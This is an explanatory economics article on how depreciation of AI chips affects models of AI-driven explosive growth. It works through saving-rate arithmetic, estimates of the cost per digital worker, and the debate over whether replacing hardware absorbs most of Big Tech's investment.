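# Depreciation of computing hardware and its effect on AI-driven growth

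## How a stock of computing hardware is built up and lost

Computing hardware is a form of capital that its owners buy, run for some years and then replace. Depreciation is the value that a stock of capital loses each year, and economists write the yearly rate as δ (delta). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) lists rates of about 3% for factory buildings and between 6 and 16% for most factory machinery. Growth economists often assume a rate closer to 30% for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence.

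The difference matters if AI comes to do the work of people. Output will then depend on the compute stock, meaning all the computing hardware in use at a given time, measured by the calculations it can do per year. Some economists think that such an economy could grow explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. In round terms that is growth of 30% a year or more, about ten times the pace of today's rich economies. (The comparison with the highest earlier level keeps out a mere recovery from a crash.)

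### The accumulation equation

Each year the owners of hardware add some and lose some:

change in stock = new investment − δ × stock

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth from the research group Epoch AI, uses the equation in the form dQ/dt = I × H − δQ. Q is the compute stock, I is spending on new hardware in dollars, and H is hardware efficiency, the calculations per year that one dollar of new hardware buys. Epoch AI priced Nvidia's H100 chip at about $30,000, and the chip could do about 3 × 10²² calculations a year, so H is around 10¹⁸.

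Take a company with 100 chips that buys 40 more every year and loses 30% of whatever it held when the year began.

| Year | Chips at start | Lost | Bought | Chips at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 33 | 40 | 117 |
| 3 | 117 | 35 | 40 | 122 |

Gross investment, all the spending on new capital, is 40 chips every year. Net investment, what remains after replacing the losses, shrinks from 10 chips to 7 and then to 5, because losses grow with the stock while purchases stay the same. Losses equal purchases when the stock reaches 133 chips (40 ÷ 0.30), and from then on every chip the company buys replaces an old one.

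As hardware improves, the same money buys more computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of roughly 2.5 years for the price of computing, which works out to about 32% more computing for the same money each year. At that rate, the company adds the equivalent of 40 chips in the first year, 53 in the second and 70 in the third, and ends with the equivalent of 160 instead of 122. Better hardware improves only the new chips, while better software lets every chip in the stock do more. *GATE* therefore models the two kinds of progress separately.

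Hardware is more expensive to add quickly. A chip factory takes around two years to go from construction to production, and in *GATE* the cost of new hardware rises more than proportionally with the amount buyers add in a year. Replacement chips count towards that amount, so having to replace 30% of a fleet each year also makes expanding it more expensive.

### Why growth usually settles down

In an ordinary economy, the whole capital stock behaves like the company's chips. Output takes both capital and labour. Capital accumulates with output, because a society can turn part of its output into more machines, but labour does not, and the scarcer of the two holds output back (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). In a standard model in which capital has a weight of 0.3, doubling the machines for the same number of workers raises output by only 23%. If the saving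 rate (the share of output that people invest instead of consuming) stays the same, investment also rises by 23%, while the cost of replacement doubles. Eventually replacement takes up all the investment. After that, income per head rises only as technology makes each worker more productive, which it has done at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

In such an economy, a higher depreciation rate δ makes the capital stock settle at a lower level and leaves people poorer. It does not change the long-run growth rate, which is determined by technology.

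A shortage of workers limits output more when more of the work still needs them. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) treats production as a long list of necessary tasks, of which machines perform a share f. Doubling the number of machines multiplies output by 2 to the power f, so output rises by 32% when machines do 40% of the tasks, by 87% when they do 90%, and by 100% only when they do all of them.

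### When money can buy labour

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) describe artificial labour as doing a worker's tasks but accumulating like capital, because investors can own it and order more of it. They ask when the income from machines and artificial labour yields enough saving, without workers' savings, to cover both the expansion of automation and its upkeep, which depends on depreciation.

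A convenient unit of artificial labour is the digital worker: enough AI hardware and software to do one average worker's job. Erdil and Besiroglu write one accumulation equation for digital workers and another for ordinary capital. Part of investment buys digital workers at a cost of c dollars each, the rest buys other machines and buildings, and each stock loses its own δ. If both stocks double, output doubles, because production no longer needs anything that money cannot buy. Output is then proportional to capital:

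Y = XW

W is the dollar value of all the capital, digital workers included, and X is the output that a dollar of it yields in a year. The cheaper the digital worker, the higher X. With a saving rate of s, people invest sXW each year and lose δW. Dividing the difference by W gives the growth rate:

g = sX − δ

The stock no longer levels off. Investment and losses both grow in proportion to W, so as long as sX is larger than δ, losses never catch up with investment and the economy keeps growing at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek, who derive the same result, interpret X as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. Each additional percentage point of depreciation now lowers the growth rate by one percentage point.

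Latham-Proença gives an example with values from an earlier model by Korinek and Suh. A dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output a year, investment takes 56% of output, and the depreciation rate δ is 10%, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year. If δ were 30% and the other values stayed the same, the economy would shrink by 2% a year. But growth also depends on the investment share and the output per dollar of capital. An investment share of 25% and a δ of 5% also give 18% growth if a dollar of capital yields 92 cents. For explosive growth of 30% a year, the product of the investment share and output per dollar of capital, sX, has to reach 0.30 plus δ. That threshold is 0.30 if depreciation is negligible and 0.60 if all capital loses 30% of its value a year.

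But not all capital would lose 30% a year. The δ in the growth formula is an average in which Erdil and Besiroglu give digital workers a weight of 70% and other capital 30%. If hardware loses 30% and everything else loses, say, 5%, the average is 22.5%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also has separate depreciation rates for AI capital and ordinary capital.

The formula holds only while no other input runs short. Trammell and Korinek show that if production also needs land or another resource in fixed supply, δ affects the level of output but not its long-run growth, as it ordinarily does. With a land share of only 5%, though, full automation would still raise steady growth more than tenfold, as long as technology keeps improving.

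### One chip, four kinds of depreciation

So far δ has stood for whatever a stock loses, but people who measure depreciation use the word for several different things. The following example shows how much these can differ for the same chip. Suppose that a company buys a large batch of chips at $30,000 each and spreads the cost over six years in its accounts. Each year, 5% of the chips still working break, and new chips improve at the pace given above.

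Physical loss is the capacity lost when chips break or their owners switch them off for good. A surviving chip does as many calculations in its third year as in its first. Of every 100 chips in the batch, 95 still work after one year and 86 after three.

Obsolescence is the value an old chip loses because newer chips do more for the same money or power. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, and a year later the same money buys one that does 32% more. A buyer who wants calculations will then pay at most about $22,700 for the old chip. Hulten (2008) explains in *Getting Depreciation (Almost) Right* that superior machines lower the cost of production, and with it the price of what all machines produce. Each older machine then earns less, so its owner retires it sooner, even though it does as much work as before until then.

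Economic depreciation includes both. Hulten and Wykoff (1980), in *Economic Depreciation and the Taxation of Structures in United States Manufacturing Industries*, define it as the change in an asset's price from ageing, measured as the price of an asset of a given age minus the price, on the same date, of one a year older. Comparing prices on a single date excludes the effects of inflation and of shortages that raise the price of every chip. They call it "a price concept" because it depends on markets and even tax law as well as on engineering. Second-hand prices come only from assets that survive, so Hulten and Wykoff multiplied each price by the probability of surviving to that age, which amounts to valuing scrapped assets at zero. With the same correction, the average chip in the batch is worth $21,600 after a year, a loss of 28%, of which obsolescence accounts for 24 percentage points.

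Accounting depreciation follows a schedule based on the hardware's estimated useful life, the number of years over which the company spreads the cost. The company might charge $5,000 a year for six years, for example, whatever happens to the market price. If it revises the estimate, US rules require it to change the charges for the current and future years but not for past years, according to a guide by the accounting firm PwC.

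| Years since purchase | Share of batch still working | Value of a working chip | Average value, counting broken chips as zero | Value in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | 95% | $22,700 | $21,600 | $25,000 |
| 2 | 90% | $17,200 | $15,600 | $20,000 |
| 3 | 86% | $13,100 | $11,200 | $15,000 |

Actual prices will not fall this smoothly. *Accounting for Obsolescence*, a BEA working paper, uses "depreciation" for the gradual decline in value that comes with age and "unexpected obsolescence" for a sudden, sharp drop.

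The choice of depreciation measure greatly affects the stock that the accumulation equation gives. A company that starts with 100 chips and buys 40 a year has 122 after three years if it loses 30% annually, but almost 200 if it loses only the 5% that break. A rate based on prices suits a stock counted in dollars, while a rate based on breakdowns and retirements suits a stock counted in calculations. *GATE* applies a rate of about 30%, which covers both hardware failure and obsolescence, to a stock counted in calculations.

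### Turning lives into yearly rates

A rate of 30% a year can also correspond to quite different lifetimes. If every chip has a 30% chance of failing each year, whatever its age, the mean life is 1 ÷ 0.30, or 3.3 years. Erdil and Besiroglu use this conversion when they estimate hardware's useful life as about 1/δ, where δ is the annual rate. Some chips would last much longer than the mean, with 12% still running after six years.

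Official statisticians at BEA instead calculate the depreciation rate by dividing a number called the declining-balance factor by an asset's service life. For equipment without good price data, BEA uses a factor of 1.65, from the work of Hulten and Wykoff. A service life of 5.5 years then gives the same 30%. A factor above one makes sense because an asset's value can fall faster than its capacity. A machine that works perfectly until a known retirement date still loses value every year, because fewer years of earnings remain. BEA's table gives office and accounting equipment a seven-year life and a 31% rate, and custom software a five-year life and a 33% rate. Computers have their own rates, from a separate study. The factor is partly a convention, and another BEA paper, *Implications of Geometric Cohort Depreciation*, describes it as "typically set to 1 or 2 but never really explained".

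| Declining-balance factor | Life that matches 30% a year | Yearly rate that matches a six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 years | 17% |
| 1.65 | 5.5 years | 27.5% |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 33% |

Companies write off AI chips over five or six years, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). A six-year accounting life may be much closer to a 30% depreciation rate than it seems. The six-year life means a yearly charge of one sixth, or 17%, of the original cost, while the 30% rate applies to the remaining value. If a company buys the same number of chips every year at a steady price, the book value of its fleet averages half the original cost, so the yearly charge is one third of book value. The charge is a smaller share of book value in a fast-growing fleet, because its chips are newer on average. Neither the six-year life nor the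 30% rate measures how many chips have stopped working.

There are three views of how hardware depreciation affects growth. The first is that a higher saving rate can offset fast depreciation. The second is that replacing old hardware will take up most of the investment. The third is that an outdated chip still provides computing power, so a depreciation rate that includes obsolescence overstates how much computing power the economy has to replace.

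## The case that higher saving can pay for fast depreciation

In the growth formula g = sX − δ, a society whose capital loses value faster can keep its growth rate by investing a larger share of output. As one of their arguments that AI could bring explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated from US figures that people would have to save about 20% of output if depreciation were negligible, and about 40% if all capital lost 30% of its value a year.

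In this deliberately simple calculation, technology does not improve and hardware prices stay constant, so all growth comes from buying more digital workers and more of the machines and buildings that go with them.

### From a $15,000 worker to 30% growth

Output in the model depends on two stocks:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is the number of human and digital workers, K is the dollar value of all other capital, and A is the level of productivity. A 1% increase in workers raises output by about 0.7%, and a 1% increase in other capital raises it by about 0.3%.

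A is set to about 2,337 so that the equation fits the US economy of 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output.

The cost per digital worker, c, comes from a comparison with the human brain. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess was that the brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the output of each dollar of hardware at 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a year. Dividing the brain's yearly figure by the hardware's gives a cost of $15,000 to run a worker's mind on software as efficient as the brain. This leaves out the cost of training the AI, which Erdil and Besiroglu expect to be spread over a vast number of copies.

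Investors then have to divide their money between digital workers and everything else. With these exponents, growth is fastest when 70% of investment buys digital workers. Each $15,000 worker then comes with $6,400 of other capital, $21,400 in all, and the production function gives the pair an output of about $32,400 a year. A dollar of capital therefore yields $1.51 a year, which is X in the growth formula:

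X = A × 0.7^0.7 × 0.3^0.3 ÷ c^0.7 = 2,337 × 0.543 ÷ 838 ≈ 1.51

In the US in 2019, a dollar of capital yielded only 29 cents. This yield, X, is much higher in the model because investors can buy digital workers cheaply. The average American worker produced about $111,000 in 2019, more than seven times the assumed price of a digital worker.

With a saving rate of 20% and no depreciation, the growth rate is 0.20 × 1.51, or 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu express the same result as a ceiling on the cost per digital worker:

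c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At 20% saving the ceiling is $15,000, exactly their estimate of the cost. They point out that Western countries have historically saved at about this rate and that Japan, China and Singapore have saved much more. But because the ceiling is no higher than the estimated cost, anything that lowers output per dollar or adds a loss would either reduce growth or require more saving.

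### What depreciation adds to the bill

The 20% figure holds only if both stocks depreciate at rates far below 30% a year, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their main calculation. In a footnote they drop that assumption and arrive at 40%. Rearranging the growth formula for growth of 30% gives the required saving rate:

s = (0.30 + δ) ÷ X

| Yearly depreciation of all capital | Saving rate for 30% growth | Growth at 20% saving |
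|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 10% | 26% | 20% |
| 20% | 33% | 10% |
| 30% | 40% | about 0% |
| 50% | 53% | −20% |

The footnote's arithmetic is correct, and a 40% saving rate does restore explosive growth. But the last column shows that if saving stays at 20% and depreciation is 30%, replacement uses up all the investment and the economy stops growing. The comparison with ordinary Western saving rates therefore no longer helps the argument once everything depreciates at 30%. The argument then depends on people saving twice as much, and whether they would is a separate question.

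At 40% saving, half of all investment replaces the capital lost to depreciation during the year, and the other half adds to the capital stock. People consume 60% of output instead of the 80% they would consume at 20% saving. If output grows 30% a year, their consumption would reach 78% of initial output after one year (0.60 × 1.30) and soon after would pass the 80% consumed in a stagnant economy with 20% saving.

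### Chips and buildings at different rates

Losing 30% of all capital every year is an extreme assumption, because the factories, offices and power lines in K last far longer than chips. Erdil and Besiroglu use a weighted average, which is 22.5% if compute loses 30% a year and other capital loses 5%. With that average, the required saving rate is 0.525 ÷ 1.51, or about 35%.

That is close, but it is an approximation. In steady growth both stocks grow at the same rate g, so purchases of each have to cover both its growth and its losses:

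- for digital workers, (g + δ_L) × cL = 0.7 × sY
- for other capital, (g + δ_K) × K = 0.3 × sY

Solving these for L and K and putting the results into the production function gives the exact condition:

(g + δ_L)^0.7 × (g + δ_K)^0.3 = sX

For 30% growth, the left side is 0.60^0.7 × 0.35^0.3, or 0.51, and the required saving rate is about 34%. The weighted average slightly overstates the required saving rate because it assumes that hardware makes up 70% of the capital stock. Hardware gets 70% of the investment, but it depreciates faster, so in steady growth it makes up only about 58% of the stock.

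The difference between the two formulas is larger at low saving rates. With 20% saving, the weighted average gives growth of 8% a year and the exact condition gives about 10%. Growth of 10% is a third of the explosive rate, but still several times the growth of any rich country today.

| Yearly depreciation of compute (other capital 5%) | Saving rate for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% |
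| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 41% |

Raising the depreciation rate of compute from 5% to 30% therefore adds about 11 percentage points to the required saving rate. This increase is large but much smaller than the doubling in the footnote. This is the fairest version of the claim that saving can pay for fast depreciation.

### The cost per digital worker matters more

The required saving rate also depends, through X, on c, the cost per digital worker. Doubling c raises it by 62%, because 2^0.7 is 1.62. Raising the depreciation rate of compute from 5% to 30% has the same effect as making digital workers 71% more expensive, and estimates of c differ by far more than 71%.

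| Cost per digital worker | Output per dollar of capital (X) | Saving rate, no depreciation | Saving rate, compute 30% and other capital 5% | Saving rate, all capital 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,600 | 3.02 | 10% | 17% | 20% |
| $15,000 | 1.51 | 20% | 34% | 40% |
| $25,000 | 1.06 | 28% | 48% | 57% |
| $36,000 | 0.82 | 37% | 62% | 73% |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 99% | impossible | impossible |

Erdil and Besiroglu do not know whether robots able to do most physical jobs will cost more or less than the computing. If a digital worker needed, for example, $21,000 of robotics on top of its computer, it would cost $36,000. People would then have to save 37% of output with no depreciation, and 73% if all capital depreciated by 30% a year.

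The $150,000 row corresponds to a brain that does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, at the higher end of Carlsmith's estimates, instead of 10¹⁵. Almost all output would then have to go into investment even if nothing ever wore out. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that in that case explosive growth "looks unlikely with current prices".

A low c helps just as much. When c is $5,600, a 20% saving rate is enough for explosive growth even if all capital loses 30% of its value a year.

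### Checking the $15,000

In the accumulation equation, c has to be a purchase price in dollars per worker, not a yearly rental price. In a footnote on hardware costs, Erdil and Besiroglu include a three-year chip life and an energy bill. The depreciation rate already accounts for the chip's life, so adding replacement costs to c would count them twice. Electricity is a running cost that the owner pays out of each year's output, so it doesn't belong in c either.

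Their result still has the right units, because dividing 3 × 10²² calculations per year by a hardware efficiency of 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per year per dollar gives an amount in dollars. The inputs are more doubtful. The footnote gives an H100's speed as about 4,000 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, a rating that applies when the chip can skip zeros. Price and performance data from Epoch AI imply about 2,000 trillion.

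At the faster speed and a price of $30,000, a dollar of hardware would do 4.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a year, about twice the paper's figure of 2 × 10¹⁸. Other costs would have to add about $30,000 per chip to bring the result down to the paper's figure, and electricity costs far less than that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or about 1.6 kilowatts each. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity would cost about $4,100 per H100 equivalent.

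At the slower speed, a $30,000 chip does 2.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations a year per dollar without any energy bill. Half an H100 then matches one brain, at a cost of $15,000. So the estimate is about right for the price of the chip alone in 2023. (The figure of around 10¹⁸ given earlier for hardware efficiency is for 16-bit numbers, on which the chip is half as fast.)

Chips also need buildings, cooling and power equipment. With these included, New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which puts the cost of a digital worker at $25,000. This is a high estimate, because part of the money pays for things that last much longer than chips and that the model arguably already includes in K.

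Newer chips bring the cost down. According to Epoch AI, an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, and the next-generation GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar. If that gain carries over to 8-bit work, the chips for one digital worker cost about $5,600. Based on the table above, this lower cost alone would offset a 30% loss on all capital, with saving still at 20%.

All these figures assume that chips run at their peak speed, which they rarely do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips serving AI models achieve between 5% and 30% of peak speed. Under that assumption, the brain comparison gives only about 100,000 workers for the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, or almost five chips per worker. At 2025 prices that is around $125,000 per worker, and explosive growth would require a saving rate of 87% before counting any depreciation.

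But the brain comparison may be a poor guide, because AI systems do not have to work the way brains do. Epoch AI also made an estimate from tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but on software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day of human work. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million digital workers on the same hardware, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

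At $26,000 a chip, a digital worker costs about $1,800 at the median, with an interval from about $40 to $31,000. Even the top of that range is far below the brain method's estimate of $125,000. But the range covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, while a digital worker in the growth model has to do an average worker's whole job, including the parts that AI still cannot do.

More recent measurements show how strongly c depends on the AI model that the hardware runs. NVIDIA describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and counts how many a system can run at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and an older H200 only 1.4. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, about as many as 4.2 full-time employees,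 so one GB300 could supply the hours of about 240 people. Even if the chip and its share of the data centre cost $100,000, that would be only about $400 per worker.

The most capable models need much more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough DeepSeek V4 Pro agents to work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. With top models, the same chips would supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million employees. Each hour of work therefore needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware, which raises the $400 to roughly $5,000 to $24,000.

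The original $15,000 lies within this range, which is reassuring, though partly a coincidence. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of an average employee's. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. Until AI can do whole jobs, any estimate of the cost per digital worker depends as much on guesses about future software as on facts about chips.

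### Sixty times less capital per worker

The high value of X also depends on how production responds when workers become abundant. The average American worker had about $389,000 of capital in 2019, counting buildings, vehicles and machines. In the calculation, a digital worker has $6,400 of capital, about one sixtieth of that, but produces 29% as much as the average American worker. This may be plausible for a programmer, but it is less plausible for a lorry driver or a nurse, whose work needs a vehicle or a hospital.

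The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. The production function above has an elasticity of 1. Elsewhere in their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US studies that puts the plausible range for capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. The calculation can be repeated with these values, using the same 2019 starting figures and the same cost of $15,000 per digital worker.

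| Elasticity of substitution | Output per dollar of capital (X) | Saving rate, no depreciation | Saving rate, all capital 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.87 | 1.18 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.45 | 0.51 | 58% | impossible |

At the low end of the range, even free digital workers would not produce explosive growth with a 20% saving rate. Ordinary capital would be the scarce input, and a dollar of it could yield at most about 76 cents a year. The depreciation of chips would hardly matter, because investors would spend nearly all their money on other things.

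This seems a more serious weakness in the argument than the depreciation rate. Still, the studies behind the range covered changes in capital per worker much smaller than sixtyfold. Over time, an economy full of digital workers might also develop production methods that need fewer buildings and machines. Technological progress, which the calculation leaves out, would also raise X.

### A price that would not stay put

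Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their calculation is static, meaning it ignores how demand would affect the price of computing. The size of the first year's purchases shows how much this could matter. A fifth of US output in 2019 was $4 trillion. Investors would at first spend almost all of it on digital workers, because the economy already has plenty of other capital. At $15,000 each, $4 trillion would buy 267 million digital workers, which is more than the number of people employed in the United States.

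No industry could deliver so many chips in a year. According to Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips was about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at a yearly rate, so purchases would have to rise about seventeenfold. Buyers would either bid up the price or have to wait. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

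*GATE* includes both the 30% depreciation rate and the rising cost of fast expansion. Potlogea and Ho (2025) still report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges arise in the model more easily than they expected, and that the model supports much larger investments in AI. So these two factors do not rule out explosive growth in a fuller model, given its other assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

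Another objection is that people may not want ever more of the same goods. When a population doubles, twice as many people can consume the same kinds of goods, but AI workers do not consume in this way, so output per human has to rise instead. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection and think it makes explosive growth significantly harder if AI fails to speed up research. They answer that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology.

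They call the whole calculation a toy model and say they do not strongly endorse its conclusions. Based on this and other arguments, their overall judgement is that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI comes to automate nearly all work.

### When capital arrives late

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so an economy cannot turn savings into working capital at once. Erdil and Besiroglu test this by letting actual investment, I, move gradually towards the amount that people save:

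dI/dt = η × (sY − I)

The smaller η is, the slower the adjustment. Its inverse, 1/η, is the average delay in years between saving and investment. Without depreciation, the growth rate becomes

g = (η ÷ 2) × (√(1 + 4sX ÷ η) − 1)

If η equals sX, growth falls to 62% of what it would be without delays. With 20% saving, this corresponds to a delay of 3.3 years and cuts growth from 30% to about 19% a year. They consider this loss much smaller than the uncertainty about the other inputs and conclude that they can safely ignore it.

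That conclusion is somewhat too optimistic. The test assumes that a dollar of capital produces two thirds of a dollar of output a year, while the paper's main calculation implies $1.50. Without delays, the economy would grow faster at the higher figure, so delays matter more. At 20% saving, an 18-month delay lowers the growth rate by 15% at the test's figure and by 25% at the higher one.

The test also leaves out depreciation. Adding it gives a simple result for an economy in which both stocks face the same delay and depreciation rate:

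sX = (g + δ) × (1 + g ÷ η)

The effects of delay and depreciation multiply. Hardware that arrives today was paid for when output was smaller, but it has to replace losses from a stock that has since grown. If the two stocks depreciate at different rates, the same factor, 1 + g ÷ η, applies to the exact condition given earlier.

| Average delay | Saving rate for 30% growth, no depreciation | Compute 30%, other capital 5% | All capital 30% |
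|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 34% | 40% |
| 1 year | 26% | 44% | 52% |
| 2 years | 32% | 54% | 64% |
| 3.3 years | 40% | 68% | 79% |

With a two-year delay, about the time it takes to build a chip factory, people would have to save 54% of output to reach 30% growth if compute depreciated by 30% a year. If digital workers were cheaper, at $5,600 each, the required saving rate would fall to 27% with the same delay.

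## The case that replacement will absorb most of the investment

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model economy, with a 40% saving rate and a 30% depreciation rate, half of all investment goes to replacing depreciated capital. Critics of the current AI build-out think that the share is already higher and that record spending adds much less to the capital stock than it seems to.

Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). These plans total as much as $828 billion. The first four companies spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). All these figures include spending to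 replace old equipment.

### Capital churn

The best-known version of the argument is *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026), from the investment firm Research Affiliates. It contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and railway tracks, which lasted 40 to 45 years, so almost all the money invested in them during a boom added to the capital stock. AI chips rarely break, but Nvidia releases better ones every year, and the old ones soon earn too little to justify their price.

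Brightman uses falling rental prices to estimate what an H100 earns in each year of its life. The estimates reported in Tully (2026), *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, include a profit of $36,000 in the second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in the fourth. The loss counts part of the chip's original price and a return on the money invested as costs. The chip still covers its running costs, so its owner keeps using it, but Brightman concludes that its economic life is only about three years. On that basis, companies have to replace roughly a third of their equipment every year "just to maintain capacity".

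Bloomberg expected the four largest companies to spend $650 billion in 2026. Brightman calculates that only about $215 billion of this is a net addition to capital if the equipment lasts three years, and $125 billion if it lasts two. He calls this capital churn, and told Tully that the companies resemble supermarkets restocking their shelves. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disagrees and puts the useful life of the company's chips and servers at five to six years.

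The result depends on how Brightman calculates depreciation as well as on the three-year life. His figures fit a method in which equipment loses a third of its cost each year, including a full year's loss in the year of purchase. Spending was about $250 billion in 2024 and, to fit his results, about $400 billion in 2025. Replacement is then a third of the three-year total, or $433 billion, which leaves roughly $215 billion of the $650 billion. But companies buy equipment throughout the year, so on average they own it for only half of the first year. Charging half a year's loss for that year reduces replacement to about $350 billion, or 54% of spending.

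Brightman also applies the short life to buildings. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet said servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter. The other 35% went to data centres, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If all four companies had always divided their spending this way, and the buildings lasted 20 years, replacement would be about $260 billion, or 40% of spending. Even with a two-year life for the hardware, it would be 47%, which is still a heavy burden but less than half of the investment.

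The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has expressed a milder version of the worry. Its financial stability report, *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), estimates from the accounts of ten large cloud companies that their property and equipment lasts about seven years on average, but warns that advanced chips could become obsolete within two. If the average were three years, the companies' operating profit would fall by an amount equal to more than 9% of revenue. If they borrowed all the extra money they needed to maintain their assets, their debts would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion.

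This test is severe because it again applies the three-year life to buildings as well. The IMF considers obsolescence a business risk and sees no imminent threat to financial stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) similarly concludes that short reinvestment cycles are not holding the economy back now but could add to economic risks over the medium term.

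### Replacement's share of investment

How much of the investment goes to replacement depends on growth as well as on depreciation. In steady growth, gross investment has to cover both the expansion of the stock and its losses, or (g + δ) × stock. Replacement is δ × stock, so:

replacement share = δ ÷ (g + δ)

If δ is 30%, replacement takes 75% of investment when the stock grows 10% a year and 50% when it grows 30%. If the stock grows to 2.5 times its size each year, g is 1.5 in yearly steps and the share is 17%, but this ignores losses on chips bought during the year. If growth and losses instead compound continuously, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.92, and the share is about 25%.

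| Growth of the stock | Replacement share, δ = 5% | δ = 30% | δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| 30% a year | 14% | 50% | 63% |
| 10% a year | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The world's stock of AI computing is growing at about the pace in the first row. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the average since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. With a δ of 30%, replacement would take 24% of new computing at the latest rate and 20% at the longer-run average.

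Purchases are growing at a similar pace. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the growth in 2023 at about sixfold. They note that an apparent further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

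Estimates based on cumulative sales are little help in measuring δ, because they do not subtract chips that have broken or that owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year and 30% of the stock were lost annually, about 11 million would remain. These losses would make the stock smaller without slowing its growth, which would stay at 2.5-fold a year as long as buyers could keep increasing their purchases at that rate.

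### When the build-out levels off

Replacement takes up a large share of investment when purchases stop growing. In a simple example, an industry starts with 100 units of computing and loses 30% of its stock each year. It increases the stock 2.5-fold a year for two years, then buys the same amount of computing every year.

| Year | Units at start | Lost | Bought | Units at end | Replacement share |
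|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 180 | 250 | 17% |
| 2 | 250 | 75 | 450 | 625 | 17% |
| 3 | 625 | 188 | 450 | 887 | 42% |
| 4 | 887 | 266 | 450 | 1,071 | 59% |
| 5 | 1,071 | 321 | 450 | 1,200 | 71% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 360 | 450 | 1,290 | 80% |

Purchases never fall in this example, yet growth of the stock drops from 150% a year to 42% in the third year and 7% in the sixth. The stock stops growing at 1,500 units. Critics fear this outcome, in which most purchases only replace existing hardware, and it would arrive within a few years of the boom's end. The result depends heavily on δ. If the industry lost only 5% of its stock a year from the third year on, replacement would take just 20% of purchases in the sixth.

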